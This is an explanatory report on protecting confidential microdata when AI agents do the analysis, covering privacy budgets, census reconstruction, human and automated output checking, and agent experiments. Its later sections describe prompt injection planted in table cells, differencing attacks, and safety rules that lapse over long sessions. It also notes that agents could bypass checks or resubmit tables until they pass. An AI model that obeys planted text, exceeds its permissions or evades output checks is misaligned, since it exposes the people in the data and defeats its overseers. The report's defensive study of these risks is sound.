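An agent chooses each question after reading the previous answer, and it may also choose how accurate the next answer should be. A privacy filter can handle both. Before each query, the filter adds the requested ε or ρ to the amount already used and refuses the query if the sum would exceed the budget. Simple addition remains valid for either measure even if every choice depends on earlier noisy answers. The refusal depends only on the running total, so it reveals nothing further about the records. *AVEC* (2025), a design for passing a user's questions from a device to a remote model, uses a similar cap, under which no question can use more than the user's remaining allocation.

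Without such a limit, an agent could average out the noise by repeating a query. If it asked 200 times for a patient count whose true value was 12, and each answer had fresh Laplace noise of scale 1, the average would be off by only about 0.1.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for an agent that sends a patient's medical values to an outside diagnostic service. When the service asked for the same values 16 times instead of once, its error in reconstructing them fell from 21.8% to 6.2%. The paper proposes adding noise once, storing the noisy values and computing every later answer from them. With this method, repeated requests gave the service no further information. A query interface for microdata could likewise store each noisy count and return it whenever the agent repeats the question, without using more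 of the privacy budget.

The budget also has to carry over between sessions, because an agent that could get a new budget by starting a new session would have no effective limit. Privacy losses add up across projects too, so ten projects that each receive an ε of 1 on the same file expose the people in it to a total privacy loss of up to 10 if someone combines the results.

### Where the noise goes

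In the safer arrangement, the microdata stay behind a query interface, so the agent never reads a record. For each query, the interface computes the answer, adds noise, subtracts the privacy loss from the budget and returns the noisy answer. Anything the agent then does using only the noisy answers is called post-processing, and it cannot increase the privacy loss. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's report, its next question and everything it sends to an outside company that hosts the model.

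The interface has to protect more than the numerical results. If it lists the diagnoses that occur in a district, a rare diagnosis may reveal that one patient has it, so the list should come from a public classification instead. An error message that appears only when a group is empty also reveals confidential information, and the time a query takes can do the same.

In the other arrangement, the agent reads the raw rows and the environment adds noise only to the table that the agent releases. The guarantee then covers only the numbers in that table, not the choice of table, the agent's notes or its messages to a model host. Suppose a researcher asks for the most interesting subgroup. The agent looks through the rows, notices the man who earns 270,000 and releases a noisy table headed "Income of patients aged 80 and over". His record alone has raised the probability of that heading from almost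 0 to almost 1, which violates differential privacy for any useful ε and δ, however much noise is in the cells.

Sadia and colleagues conclude that if the choice of a query depends on the private data, that choice must itself satisfy differential privacy. A standard method is to score every candidate query on the data, add noise to the scores and return only the name of the query with the best noisy score, which uses some of the privacy budget. PIMENTO has to make this choice privately because the version of a query that needs the least noise depends on the records. It found a correct version with the lowest sensitivity in 75.3% of its test cases, up to 45 percentage points more than the alternatives.

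*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) tries to apply the definition to the agent's own writing. It treats the model's reply as the random output and requires the probability of any given reply to change little when one record changes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but that alone provides no useful guarantee. The reply may well include the figure 270,000 if the man's row is in the input, but almost certainly won't if the row is missing.

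### Systems that keep the agent away from the records

Several recent systems place an agent behind an interface of this kind. *LAFA* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each person's record on that person's own device. Language models translate a question, such as how professors' salaries compare with those of doctoral students, into a sequence of permitted operations. The devices encrypt their contributions, and a server combines them and adds noise before decrypting the result.

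LAFA's privacy guarantee comes from the existing software that carries out these operations. Its experiments used 20 questions written by GPT-4o to test whether the agents produced valid and efficient plans, but did not test whether anything leaked.

*Privacy-Preserving EHR Data Transformation via Geometric Operators* (2026) describes a hospital agent that never opens the raw tables. It chooses among prepared procedures, much as it would through a query interface, and each procedure returns a geometrically transformed version of the records. The agent applies stronger transformations when a user wants to share data outside the hospital. Keeping the agent from seeing the original records does not establish that these transformations satisfy differential privacy.

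*PLANTWIN* applies the separation to hosted models. The cloud model receives only a sanitised description of the local situation and writes a plan. Local software then carries out the plan on the real data. A gatekeeper enforces limits on disclosure and can request human approval.

An agent's memory needs an interface too, because memory can carry facts from one session to the next. *DP-MemView* (2026) puts a budgeted, differentially private interface between an agent's stored memories and the model that writes its replies. It compares this interface with other methods, including an output filter that lets the model read the raw memories and then deletes sensitive phrases from the reply. The filter offers no differential privacy, because the remaining wording can still depend on what the model read.

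There is little evidence yet on how such systems perform over a whole analysis. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed privacy in agents that work with data in *Agents That Know Too Much*. They point out that methods such as differential privacy were designed for stored data and single releases, and they found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy.

### The census reconstruction and the 2020 system

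The best-known practical evidence comes from the US Census Bureau, which attacked its own published tables. The 2010 Census produced more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one inhabitant. The Bureau protected them mainly by swapping the locations of some households before it made the tables. It treated the swapped file as confidential, and when it published individual records, it released only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

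In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild the swapped file. They looked for records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity that would produce the same tables. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct when age was grouped into 38 bands.

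The team then tested what an attacker could learn about named people. In many blocks most residents share a race and ethnicity, so a correct guess proves little. A stronger test came from the 3.4 million people who were unique in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. Guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of them, but within the perfectly reconstructed blocks the attack inferred their census answers with 95% accuracy.

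Critics had already challenged an earlier version of this work, in which the Bureau said it could re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that random guessing would work almost as well as the attack. According to *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), they filled imaginary blocks with random ages and sexes drawn from national figures. They then assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, the average share of residents who belong to their block's majority. This matched 41% of records on all five characteristics, compared with 45%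 for the Bureau's attack.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) replies that this simulation instead measures the chance that a random block contains anyone of a given age and sex. A random block may well contain a 50-year-old woman, but that does not tell an attacker which reconstructed records are real.

The critics have a good case against the figure of 179 million, since a match that chance would also have produced reveals nothing new. Their objections are much weaker against the later results, because Muralidhar's argument does not apply to blocks where the attacker can confirm the reconstruction, and chance cannot explain 95% accuracy for people who differ from their neighbours. These people make up about 1% of the population, but they are the ones confidentiality rules most need to protect.

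A later criticism, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), argues that an attacker could read the records of more than nine in ten people almost directly off the published tables. It therefore rejects the Bureau's claim that only better technology had made the attack possible. But if this is right, the records were even easier to recover than the Bureau had said. The paper is more persuasive when it doubts that an attacker could also reconstruct household relationships. The Bureau did not publish tables that combine these relationships with the other characteristics in the same detail, so many different reconstructions would probably fit the published tables.

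For the 2020 Census, the Census Bureau added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. For the tables used to draw voting districts, it set ε at 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing, or 19.61 in total, with a δ of one in ten billion. An ε of 17.14 is a very weak worst-case guarantee, because it allows a result to be about 28 million times as likely with a person's record as without it.

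The case for the 2020 system therefore depends mostly on tests against actual attacks. Abowd and colleagues compared it with suppression and stronger forms of swapping, and concluded that only the 2020 system both defeated reconstruction-based attacks and kept the data accurate enough for redistricting. Many of these researchers worked for the Bureau. The two sides also disagree about how much the noise reduced accuracy.

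### The American ban on noise

The US government has since abandoned this approach for official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product they release. They must prefer coarsening, such as rounding or using wider categories, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The order makes accuracy a primary objective and does not mention reconstruction.

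The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers the methods used to protect both the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The ban does not affect products already published. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the methods of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029.

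At an event reported in The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), Bureau officials interpreted the department's motive as maintaining public trust, and said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. That is a drawback, since readers can understand a missing cell more easily than a deliberately wrong count.

But many experts cited in Brookings' *What's the noise* expect that removing noise will lead to more suppression and less geographic detail, rather than to exact and detailed tables. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say that the order moves protection closer to 1980 Census standards, which the Bureau has called insufficient. The Dinur and Nissim result supports the concern. Rounding alone cannot protect records if the Bureau keeps publishing billions of statistics, so it would have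 to publish far fewer.

Despite the ban, the Bureau says that outside researchers in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center may use other methods if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. An agent working there could therefore use a noisy query interface if the centre offered one.

Official advice elsewhere is more favourable to differential privacy but leaves the choice of ε to the data holder. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, says in undated guidance that no single value of ε suits every case and advises organisations to treat the privacy budget as "a governed resource". Someone other than the agent must therefore decide how much of the budget it can use and which other projects draw on the same budget.

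## Human checking of outputs and its automation

A data holder that adds no noise must rely on someone noticing a disclosive result before it leaves the secure environment. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, found that data centres in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK checked every output. Denmark checked all outputs from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest. Belgium, Sweden and the European Central Bank checked nothing and left researchers responsible for any errors.

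### From request to decision

Suppose a researcher asks to release the agent's first result from the invented file, a mean income of 50,000 for 12 patients. Some environments first require someone within the project to approve the release. Under the University of Sheffield's *Data egress* procedure, the researcher chooses the files and gets agreement from the lead researcher or the person accountable for the data.

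The checker then needs to know what each number means. UK LLC asks researchers to define variable names and acronyms, and to explain any number below 10 that is harmless, such as a correlation coefficient. These explanations matter more when an agent wrote the code, because the researcher may not know how the agent built a variable called "inc_adj2".

Next the checker looks at the number of people behind each figure. Dominance, where one person accounts for a large share of a total, is harder to check, because a mean of 50,000 doesn't show that one man has 45% of the total income. CASD's *Output Confidentiality Rules*, from the French centre that gives researchers remote access to official microdata, therefore require researchers to report the largest contribution to each cell as well as the count. For a regression, researchers must include the number of observations and measures of fit so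 that staff can confirm that it is a regression.

Comparing an output with earlier releases is the hardest step. Green and colleagues call the problem unsolvable in theory, because any past or future output could be combined with this one to reveal a confidential value by subtraction. Even a limited archive soon becomes too large to check in full, since 1,000 earlier outputs form about 166 million groups of three. Data holders therefore restrict the search, for example to recent outputs by the same researcher or to outputs from the same dataset.

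Comparing outputs also requires knowing what the variables mean. In an example from Green and colleagues, one output gives a maximum salary of €25,000 for people aged 18 to 23, and another gives €35,000 for those aged 18 to 24. Someone aged 24 must therefore earn €35,000. If the two surveys were months apart, some people would have moved into another age group, and a reader could only estimate how likely this was. Software that compares outputs would need to take into account that one age range contains the other and that people get older.

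In the invented file, the mean for the 12 patients passes. If the researcher returns a week later and requests the mean for the 11 patients under 80, that passes too unless the checker remembers or looks up the first request. If a different researcher made the second request, the checker would find it even harder to connect the two. Elliot (2025) notes that output checking does not cover combinations of results from different researchers.

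Finally, the checker approves the output or returns it with reasons. The researcher can then merge categories and resubmit or, in some environments, argue for an exception. Checkers at workshops for the SACRO project said these exceptions came up most weeks or every few weeks, usually over small numbers or differencing.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Under rules-based checking, an output that breaks a rule stays in the secure environment, whatever case the researcher makes for releasing it. UK LLC reviewers, for example, reject any request that breaks the threshold of 10 and ask the researcher to resubmit it. With fixed rules, researchers know in advance what will pass, staff need less statistical training, and software can apply the same rules. Participants in the DRAGoN workshop noted that automated table builders need unambiguous limits because no person sees the result before the user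 does. Administrators review users' activity and released tables afterwards.

Good rules are hard to write because they must block disclosive results and still let useful research through. A rule can also block information in one form but miss it in another. Green and colleagues give the example of a ban on percentages of 0 or 100, which would block the statement that 0% of a group went to college. The ban could easily miss a table showing that 37% of the group left school without qualifications and 63% gained school qualifications but nothing higher. These percentages add up to 100, so the table also reveals that nobody in the group went to college.

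Principles-based checking treats the limits as rules of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception by showing that the output is non-disclosive and important to the research, and that such requests are rare. The rules can be simple and strict because they don't have to suit every case. By 2020 most European data centres said they worked this way, with France as an exception. The approach needs skilled checkers and cooperative researchers, and Elliot criticises it for inconsistency.

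An agent strains both rules-based and principles-based checking. Under fixed rules, it can keep rewriting a blocked result until a version passes, and may end up with the 37% and 63% without intending to evade the rule. Under principles, it can write a fluent case for every failed output with almost no effort. The requirement that exceptions be rare depended on researchers having limited time, so an environment that admits agents would need to cap the number of exceptions. It could also accept exception requests only from the researcher, who is accountable for them.

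### What is known about volumes, delays and errors

CASD staff checked about 5,700 outputs by hand in 2024, and the number had grown by more than 20% a year on average, according to CASD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025). CASD had 720 projects, so each averaged about eight outputs that year. An agent could produce eight outputs in minutes. Elsewhere, the volume ranges from a handful to thousands of requests a year.

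SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) says that two members of staff typically check each output. The work should take minutes, but researchers in some facilities can wait ten days because of the number of requests. DRAGoN's participants reported in 2021 that the time from access to release had increased in most places. CASD says its processing time has remained short but gives no figure.

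Neither CASD's report nor SACRO's statement gives a refusal rate, an error rate or a measure of how often two checkers agree. SACRO recommends that environments monitor errors by people and machines, for example by recording incidents or how often the first checker stops an output. Those records would not include disclosive outputs that both checkers approved. An environment could estimate how often this happens by adding outputs with known faults to the queue and counting how many the checkers approve.

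Elliot considers output checking effective so far because there have been no known attacks on released statistics. This suggests attacks are rare, but it is weak evidence of checkers' accuracy, since a disclosive table can stay in a journal for years without anyone exploiting it. Most trainee checkers failed to recognise a saturated regression in the exam, which is more direct evidence and suggests that some kinds of error are common.

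### Which decisions software can take

Green and colleagues sort requests into four types, using a scheme from research on customer service.

| Type | Example | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | Simple table or ordinary regression | Software applies a rule |
| Repeater | Scatter plot of residuals | A person interprets the guidelines |
| Stranger | Result from an unfamiliar method | A statistician judges it and may write a new rule |
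| Alien | Request to take out microdata | Refusal, since the service does not offer this |

Most requests are routine ("runners"), so software could take over much of the checking. It may also be more reliable than people at tedious calculations such as dominance checks, which researchers often ignore.

Under SACRO's statement, software checks each output first and grades it green, amber or red. Green means the software found no problem or has already fixed one, amber means there may be a problem, and red means it found one. In the statement's example, a table that shows a single Asian man with a heart attack is graded red. An environment may let the software suppress or round figures automatically, but the report must record this. The environment may also reduce the usual two human checkers to one, but at least one person still reviews every output.

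The statement says that removing human oversight is neither feasible nor desirable, because outputs depend on context. It also calls for robust testing on varied data before any environment adopts such a system. SACRO's own checks are fixed rules that a person can read. The statement does not count these as AI, but says that later versions may use AI.

### Checks that run with the analysis code

SACRO's software package, ACRO, checks outputs while the analysis is running. In Python, a researcher writes "acro.crosstab" instead of "pandas.crosstab", with the same arguments. ACRO builds the requested table and a second table of the number of people in each cell, then compares the counts with the threshold. It also applies the dominance rules and shows which cells fail and why. R and Stata users have similar commands.

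ACRO's default settings require at least 10 people per cell and 10 residual degrees of freedom in a regression. The two largest contributors may account for no more than 90% of a total, and ACRO also applies a p% rule with p = 10. It treats zeros as disclosive and sends tables with negative values to a person. Staff can change these settings for their environment.

ACRO keeps the results in a list during the session, and the researcher can remove unwanted ones, add comments and request exceptions. At the end, ACRO prompts the researcher for a reason for every output that failed its checks. It records these reasons without assessing them; the example in *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* is "Trust me, I'm a professor!" ACRO then writes the files and a report for the checker.

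A pass means only that an output has met the minimum checks. At its default settings, ACRO would pass both means from the invented file. It would also pass the regression that reveals the income of 270,000 through an indicator for age 80 or over.

ACRO does not compare tables with each other. Its developers say that data holders often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that a tool which checks each command as it runs would have to find the other outputs and gather far more information about them. Part of this might be easier in an agent's session, because the program around the model could record the exact group each result describes and compare each new group with earlier ones before the agent sees the result. This would not cover releases from other projects unless they used the same log.

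The timing of suppression also matters more with an agent than with a person. ACRO leaves automatic suppression off by default, so the researcher sees the failing cells next to the warning. If a hosted agent receives the same display, those cells go to the company that runs the model, even if the researcher later removes the table. Turning suppression on would keep the cells out of ACRO's display, but an agent with direct access to the microdata could still get the figures by calling the ordinary function without the ACRO prefix.

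ACRO also prints its settings when a session starts, so an environment that keeps its dominance limits secret should hide that message from the agent.

### A classifier trained on past decisions

CASD instead uses software that learns from its checkers' decisions. The first version, introduced in 2023, was a boosting model trained on measurable features of past exports, such as file properties, with the checkers' acceptances and refusals as the correct answers. A boosting model combines many simple predictors, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. CASD's model raises alerts for an expert to review.

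In October 2025 CASD presented an improved version of its export checking system at two conferences. *An Efficient Semi-automated Data Export Checking System to Avoid Confidential Data Leakage* (2025) describes how the system divides each file into text, images and tables and extracts features from each part. The model now predicts whether each file will be accepted or refused, instead of making one prediction for the whole export, which gives it many more training examples.

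*Enhancing Statistical Disclosure Control using Large Language Models* (Rigaud, 2025) describes using language models to identify which columns contain headcounts, so that the system can check them against the minimum. Rules based on column names or layout would be unreliable, because exported tables come in many formats and a column of counts may have any name. The language models also classify whether a file contains code, structured data or ordinary text, and whether a person could read it. The results become further features for the risk model, so the language models do not approve or refuse outputs. CASD's report for 2024 described the classifier as in production and the language-model features as a prototype.

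Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Rigaud says only that the 2023 version's precision "could improve", and neither conference abstract gives a figure. Precision would probably be low even for a good model, because disclosive outputs are rare. Suppose 200 of 20,000 files are disclosive, and a model detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It would raise 180 correct alerts and 990 false ones, a precision of about 15%. The alerts could still help staff decide which files to read first, but the model would miss 20 disclosive files.

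If checkers regularly missed saturated regressions, a model trained on their decisions would learn to accept them too. Some refusals may reflect poor documentation instead of a risk to anyone. Judging files one at a time also makes it harder to notice that two of them differ by a single patient. CASD's method seems best suited to catching files that resemble earlier mistakes, whereas ACRO can calculate counts and dominance directly because it has the microdata.

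### Ten times as many requests

To estimate how agents affect checking, suppose an environment receives 2,000 outputs a year, 1% are disclosive, and checkers catch 95% of those. An agent then lets each researcher request ten times as many outputs. The checking time below assumes half an hour per output, the average France allowed for in its free allocation.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
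| Outputs requested | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Disclosive outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Caught by checkers | 19 | 190 |
| Released by mistake | 1 | 10 |
| Checking time | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Pairs of outputs | 2 million | 200 million |

The estimate of a tenfold rise in mistakes is based on checkers remaining as careful as before. Maintaining that care would take about six full-time staff instead of fewer than one, or twice as many if two people read each output. If the number of staff stayed the same, each output would get three minutes. If checkers then caught only 80% of disclosive outputs, 40 would leave the secure environment. The share of disclosive outputs could also rise, because there would be 100 times as many pairs of outputs that someone could subtract from each other.

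The simplest remedy is to request fewer outputs. If the researcher submits only the few tables needed for a paper, the checkers' workload need not grow, however many tables the agent produced while exploring the data. This does not help with a hosted model, because its provider would already have received the other tables.

Some data holders already use charges to discourage large requests. Green and colleagues describe how the Netherlands charged by volume after an initial free allocation, except for "light" outputs that staff could check in under half an hour, which were free. France and New Zealand charged for checking time beyond a free allowance, which in France was 20 outputs. Such charges would give researchers paying from a grant a reason to stop an agent from submitting everything. A limit should count statistics instead of files, or an agent could meet it by putting 100 tables into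 one spreadsheet.

Automatic refusal helps with the most obvious failures, such as rows of microdata, counts below a fixed threshold or tables with no counts attached. Suppose checkers catch 95% of 200 disclosive outputs, so ten get out. If software correctly refuses 150 of the 200 first, the 50 left for checkers are the difficult ones, such as saturated regressions and pairs of tables that differ by one person. Two or three get out if checkers still catch 95% of these, but ten get out if they catch only 80%. Automatic refusal may therefore do more to save time than to prevent mistakes, unless staff use that time on the difficult cases.

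Instant refusals also let an agent keep changing a table, for example by moving an age boundary, and resubmitting it until the software accepts it. The final version may be safe, but the checker should see the refused versions too, because the last refused table and the accepted one may differ by only one person.

DARE UK reported in mid-2026 that SOCRATES, a project led by the UK Data Service since September 2025, was exploring ways to scale up output checking, release and accreditation.

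### When checkers defer to the software

Semi-automation saves time partly by letting checkers spend less time on outputs graded green. Members of the public whom SACRO consulted saw a danger in this and said that training must keep checkers concentrating when the report is green. CNIL's *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), a literature review from the French data protection authority, identifies biases in people's trust in a system and the opacity of its suggestions as two general obstacles to human oversight. It argues that oversight works only if the person can fully assess what the system presents.

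Checkers who defer to automated grades could release many more disclosive outputs than checkers who read each output carefully. Suppose software flags 140 of 200 disclosive outputs, all of which checkers refuse, and grades the other 60 green. With the software performing equally well in both cases, checkers who read those 60 carefully and catch 80% would release 12, while checkers who approve every green output would release all 60.

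Cutting the checkers from two to one carries a similar risk. If two independent checkers together catch 95% of disclosive outputs, each alone catches about 78%. With 20 disclosive outputs a year, a single checker would let four or five out instead of one. Software can replace the second checker only if it catches the outputs that the first one misses. ACRO may catch missed dominance problems, but it won't catch differencing problems because it doesn't check for them.

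ACRO's reports are more useful here than a classifier's score because they name each test and the cells that failed. A checker can see from them that nobody has compared the table with earlier releases. An environment could also hide the software's grade for a random sample of outputs until the checker has decided. That would measure how often people and software disagree, and whether checkers become less careful when they can see the grade.

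### The UK Biobank listing

All these checks depend on data leaving only by the reviewed route. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, discuss reports from April 2026 that overseas commercial platforms were listing de-identified data on participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They treat the case as unauthorised movement of data beyond approved research governance, and argue that reviewing researchers before granting access is not enough. Oversight, in their view, has to continue afterwards, with audit logs tied to an institution that is accountable for what happens to the data.

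The listings concerned participant data, and a checker would refuse a file of individual records as soon as they opened it, so the case does not show that trained checkers misjudged a difficult statistic. If researchers had been given their own copies of the data, there was no output check to pass. If someone exported the records from a secure environment, its output check was missing, bypassed or ineffective. The listings alone do not show which happened. The first would call for keeping microdata inside a secure environment, and the second for controlling every export.

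An environment that lets researchers export files without review, or inspects only a sample, would be exposed to the second kind of failure. An agent increases that exposure if it can write to the export folder, because one mistaken command could copy the full dataset there. Software can block most such files without statistical judgement, for instance by refusing tables with one row per person or files far larger than a normal set of results. This check would have to run before the file leaves, since the data holder cannot recall copies that others have made.

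## Experiments on agents that analyse sensitive data

Output checkers see only the results that a researcher asks to take out of the secure environment. By then an agent has already prepared the data and read whatever it chose to, and it may have stopped applying some of its rules. Researchers have begun to test each of these behaviours separately, but no benchmark yet covers the whole process from raw records to release. Most of the tests used synthetic records or business databases, and none took place inside a secure environment with approved researchers.

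### Preparing data with a local model

Much of the work in a microdata project comes before any analysis, when researchers recode survey answers, merge files from different years and build variables such as household income. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested whether agents can do this preparation with models small enough to run on one good graphics card. Their benchmark, RRBench, uses real data from Next Steps, a study that has followed a group of people in England from age 14 to 32.

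Experienced researchers had written and reviewed code that turns the raw Next Steps files into 102 clean variables. The team divided this work into 20 tasks. For each one, the agent received the raw files, a description of their variables and detailed instructions, then wrote and ran R code until it had a finished dataset. Each model attempted every task three times.

Software then compared the agent's dataset with the researchers' version cell by cell. A categorical variable, such as housing type, counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched. A continuous variable had to match almost exactly. A task was complete only if all its variables were correct.

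| Model | Variables produced correctly | Tasks fully complete | Average share of a task's variables correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.7% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.8% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 74.2% | 60.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.9% | 61.7% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 53.3% | 68.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 38.3% | 62.0% |

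An eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable because it could not reliably return its code in the format the agent software required. At best, models got an average of 87.9% of a task's variables correct. In its summary for DARE UK, the team reported this figure as how often the strongest models completed tasks, but the best model got everything right in 75% of its attempts.

Agents did well on variables that mean much the same in any survey, such as sex or body mass index. No model ever completed housing tenure, which depends on categories specific to Next Steps. The best predictor of failure was the length of the prompt, most of which described the raw variables (correlation with task completion −0.75). Tasks also failed more often if the researchers' own script was long (−0.64) or combined many kinds of operation (−0.60). These three effects are hard to separate with only 20 tasks,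 because complicated variables tend to need longer prompts, longer scripts and more kinds of operation.

The detailed instructions helped a lot. When given only the names of the variables and their categories, no model got more than 67.5% of a task's variables right on average. Many of the errors involved codes for missing answers, such as "refused" or "not applicable". Under the detailed instructions, Gemma 4 31B got 86.2% of variables right, or 94.4% when missing values were left out of the comparison.

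Errors in coding missing values can still seriously distort results. Ministral 3 14B coded some "not applicable" answers about income as 1, which stands for a real answer, instead of −1. The script ran without warnings and the variable looked normal. In regressions on the faulty data, the estimated income gap between White and Black African participants at age 32 rose from £54 to £165, and the estimated effect of having been in paid work at 19 changed from −£39 to +£11. Gemma 4 31B's data gave the same coefficients as the researchers' data in all six regressions, though each had only one explanatory variable.

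Silent errors can also defeat disclosure control. Suppose a cell contains four people with a real answer and eight whose missing answers the agent has coded as real. The cell shows 12 people and passes a threshold of 10, and the checker cannot see that only four belong there. RRBench's 95% rule is too loose to rule this out, because in a file of 10,000 people a categorical variable could be wrong for 500 and still count as correct.

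Nixon and colleagues recommend that researchers review the code, especially code from smaller models. They also suggest that data holders could use local models to prepare research-ready datasets. That seems safer, because staff could check one shared dataset carefully instead of relying on every project to find its own errors. One of the paper's authors works at UK LLC, whose current rules would stop researchers from bringing in any of these models.

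### Rebuilding protected records from permitted queries

A competent agent can also help someone find out about a particular person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested six systems that answer plain-language questions by querying a database. Four were open-source agents and two were commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. The team devised 14 attack techniques and prepared 25 tests of each. Repeat runs on other language models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

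Two of the techniques recover protected records by combining permitted results, as in differencing. The user either chooses each query or gives the agent a goal and lets it plan the queries.

| Share of tests that succeeded | Four open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the queries | 8% to 44% | 0% | 12% |
| Agent plans the queries | 20% to 40% | 4% | 12% |

The attacks that the agent planned itself are more worrying for a data holder because the user needs no statistical skill. An agent that can work out which two totals to subtract could do so for anyone who describes the result they want.

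The percentages are imprecise because each comes from 25 tests. A rate of 16%, for instance, is four successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 35%. The 0% for Databricks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, so the table is not enough to conclude that Databricks is safer than BigQuery. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals indicate, because the 25 tests apply five templates to five databases and are not fully independent.

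Low rates do not always indicate caution either. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source agents, often failed to connect its task to the database. The definition of success included any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, so a success does not necessarily mean that the agent rebuilt a complete record.

Wang and colleagues ran one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with four language models to see how much the choice of model matters. The last column covers attacks in which a long session leads the agent to stop applying a policy.

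| Model in DB-GPT | User chooses the queries | Agent plans the queries | Policy lapses in a long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The choice of model mattered most when the agent planned the queries. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 10 of 25 tests, while the other three models together succeeded in 5 of 75. When the user chose the queries, the differences were smaller, and the intervals for the best and worst models overlapped. One possible reason is that a model can recognise a harmful goal when the user states it, but a series of ordinary-looking questions gives it much less reason to refuse. If so, using a more cautious model would not be enough to prevent differencing.

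These results do not predict how often records would leak from a secure environment. The users were hostile, whereas approved researchers have been vetted and risk penalties. The databases were invented and covered subjects such as finance and online retail. Wang and colleagues also attribute the attacks' success to a lack of controls such as minimum counts, query limits and differential privacy. A secure environment would have at least some of these, although minimum counts alone do not stop differencing.

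### Text in records that acts as an instruction

A language model receives the researcher's request and the contents of a table as text in the same input. It has no fully reliable way to separate instructions from data, so it may follow a command that someone has written into a record. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack can affect an honest researcher who asks an ordinary question about a file that someone else has tampered with.

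Wang and colleagues planted several kinds of misleading text in table cells, column descriptions and uploaded documents. False statements that the user had wider access rights led the open-source agents to exceed their permissions in 24% to 56% of tests, but never worked on the commercial services. Planted database commands succeeded in 0% to 48% of tests on the open-source agents, 24% on BigQuery and 0% on Databricks.

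The commercial services were far more vulnerable to false information. When a planted document contradicted the database, Databricks gave a result within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure in 80% of tests, and BigQuery did so in 84%. Such an attack would give a researcher wrong findings without necessarily disclosing confidential data.

Outsiders have fewer opportunities to plant text in a secure environment, because the data holder prepares the files. They could do so mainly through free-text survey answers, clinical notes and documents that researchers import. Wang and colleagues wrote all the planted text themselves, so their tests don't measure how common it is in real records. Harmless text might also cause problems. A clinician might write "send full history to the consultant" in a note for a colleague, but an agent could take this as part of its own task and copy the patient's history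 into a results file. Removing free-text columns that a project doesn't need would prevent both problems.

### Rules that fade in long sessions

An agent in a secure environment might start with instructions never to print individual rows or report on groups of fewer than 10 people, and then have to follow them for hours. In one of the attacks by Wang and colleagues, the user made a long series of harmless requests before asking for something the policy forbade. This worked in 0% to 64% of tests on the open-source agents, 24% on BigQuery and 0% on Databricks.

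An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its input. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models three formatting requirements and five formatting prohibitions during a scripted software-debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. In the same replies, it always included a required incident number.

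Gamage had detailed results for each rule from four models, and three of them showed this gap. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, the best model in RRBench, which broke almost none of the rules. A ban on bullet points is only a stand-in for a confidentiality rule, and Gamage did not test whether compliance with the two rules declines at the same rate. If it does, a data holder could easily miss the problem, because an agent might still put the number of patients beside every mean, as required, after it had stopped withholding means for small groups.

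A rule can also disappear from the input. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested its effect on seven models in nine scenarios. In each scenario, the agent learned a rule, did some unrelated work and then received a request that the rule prohibited.

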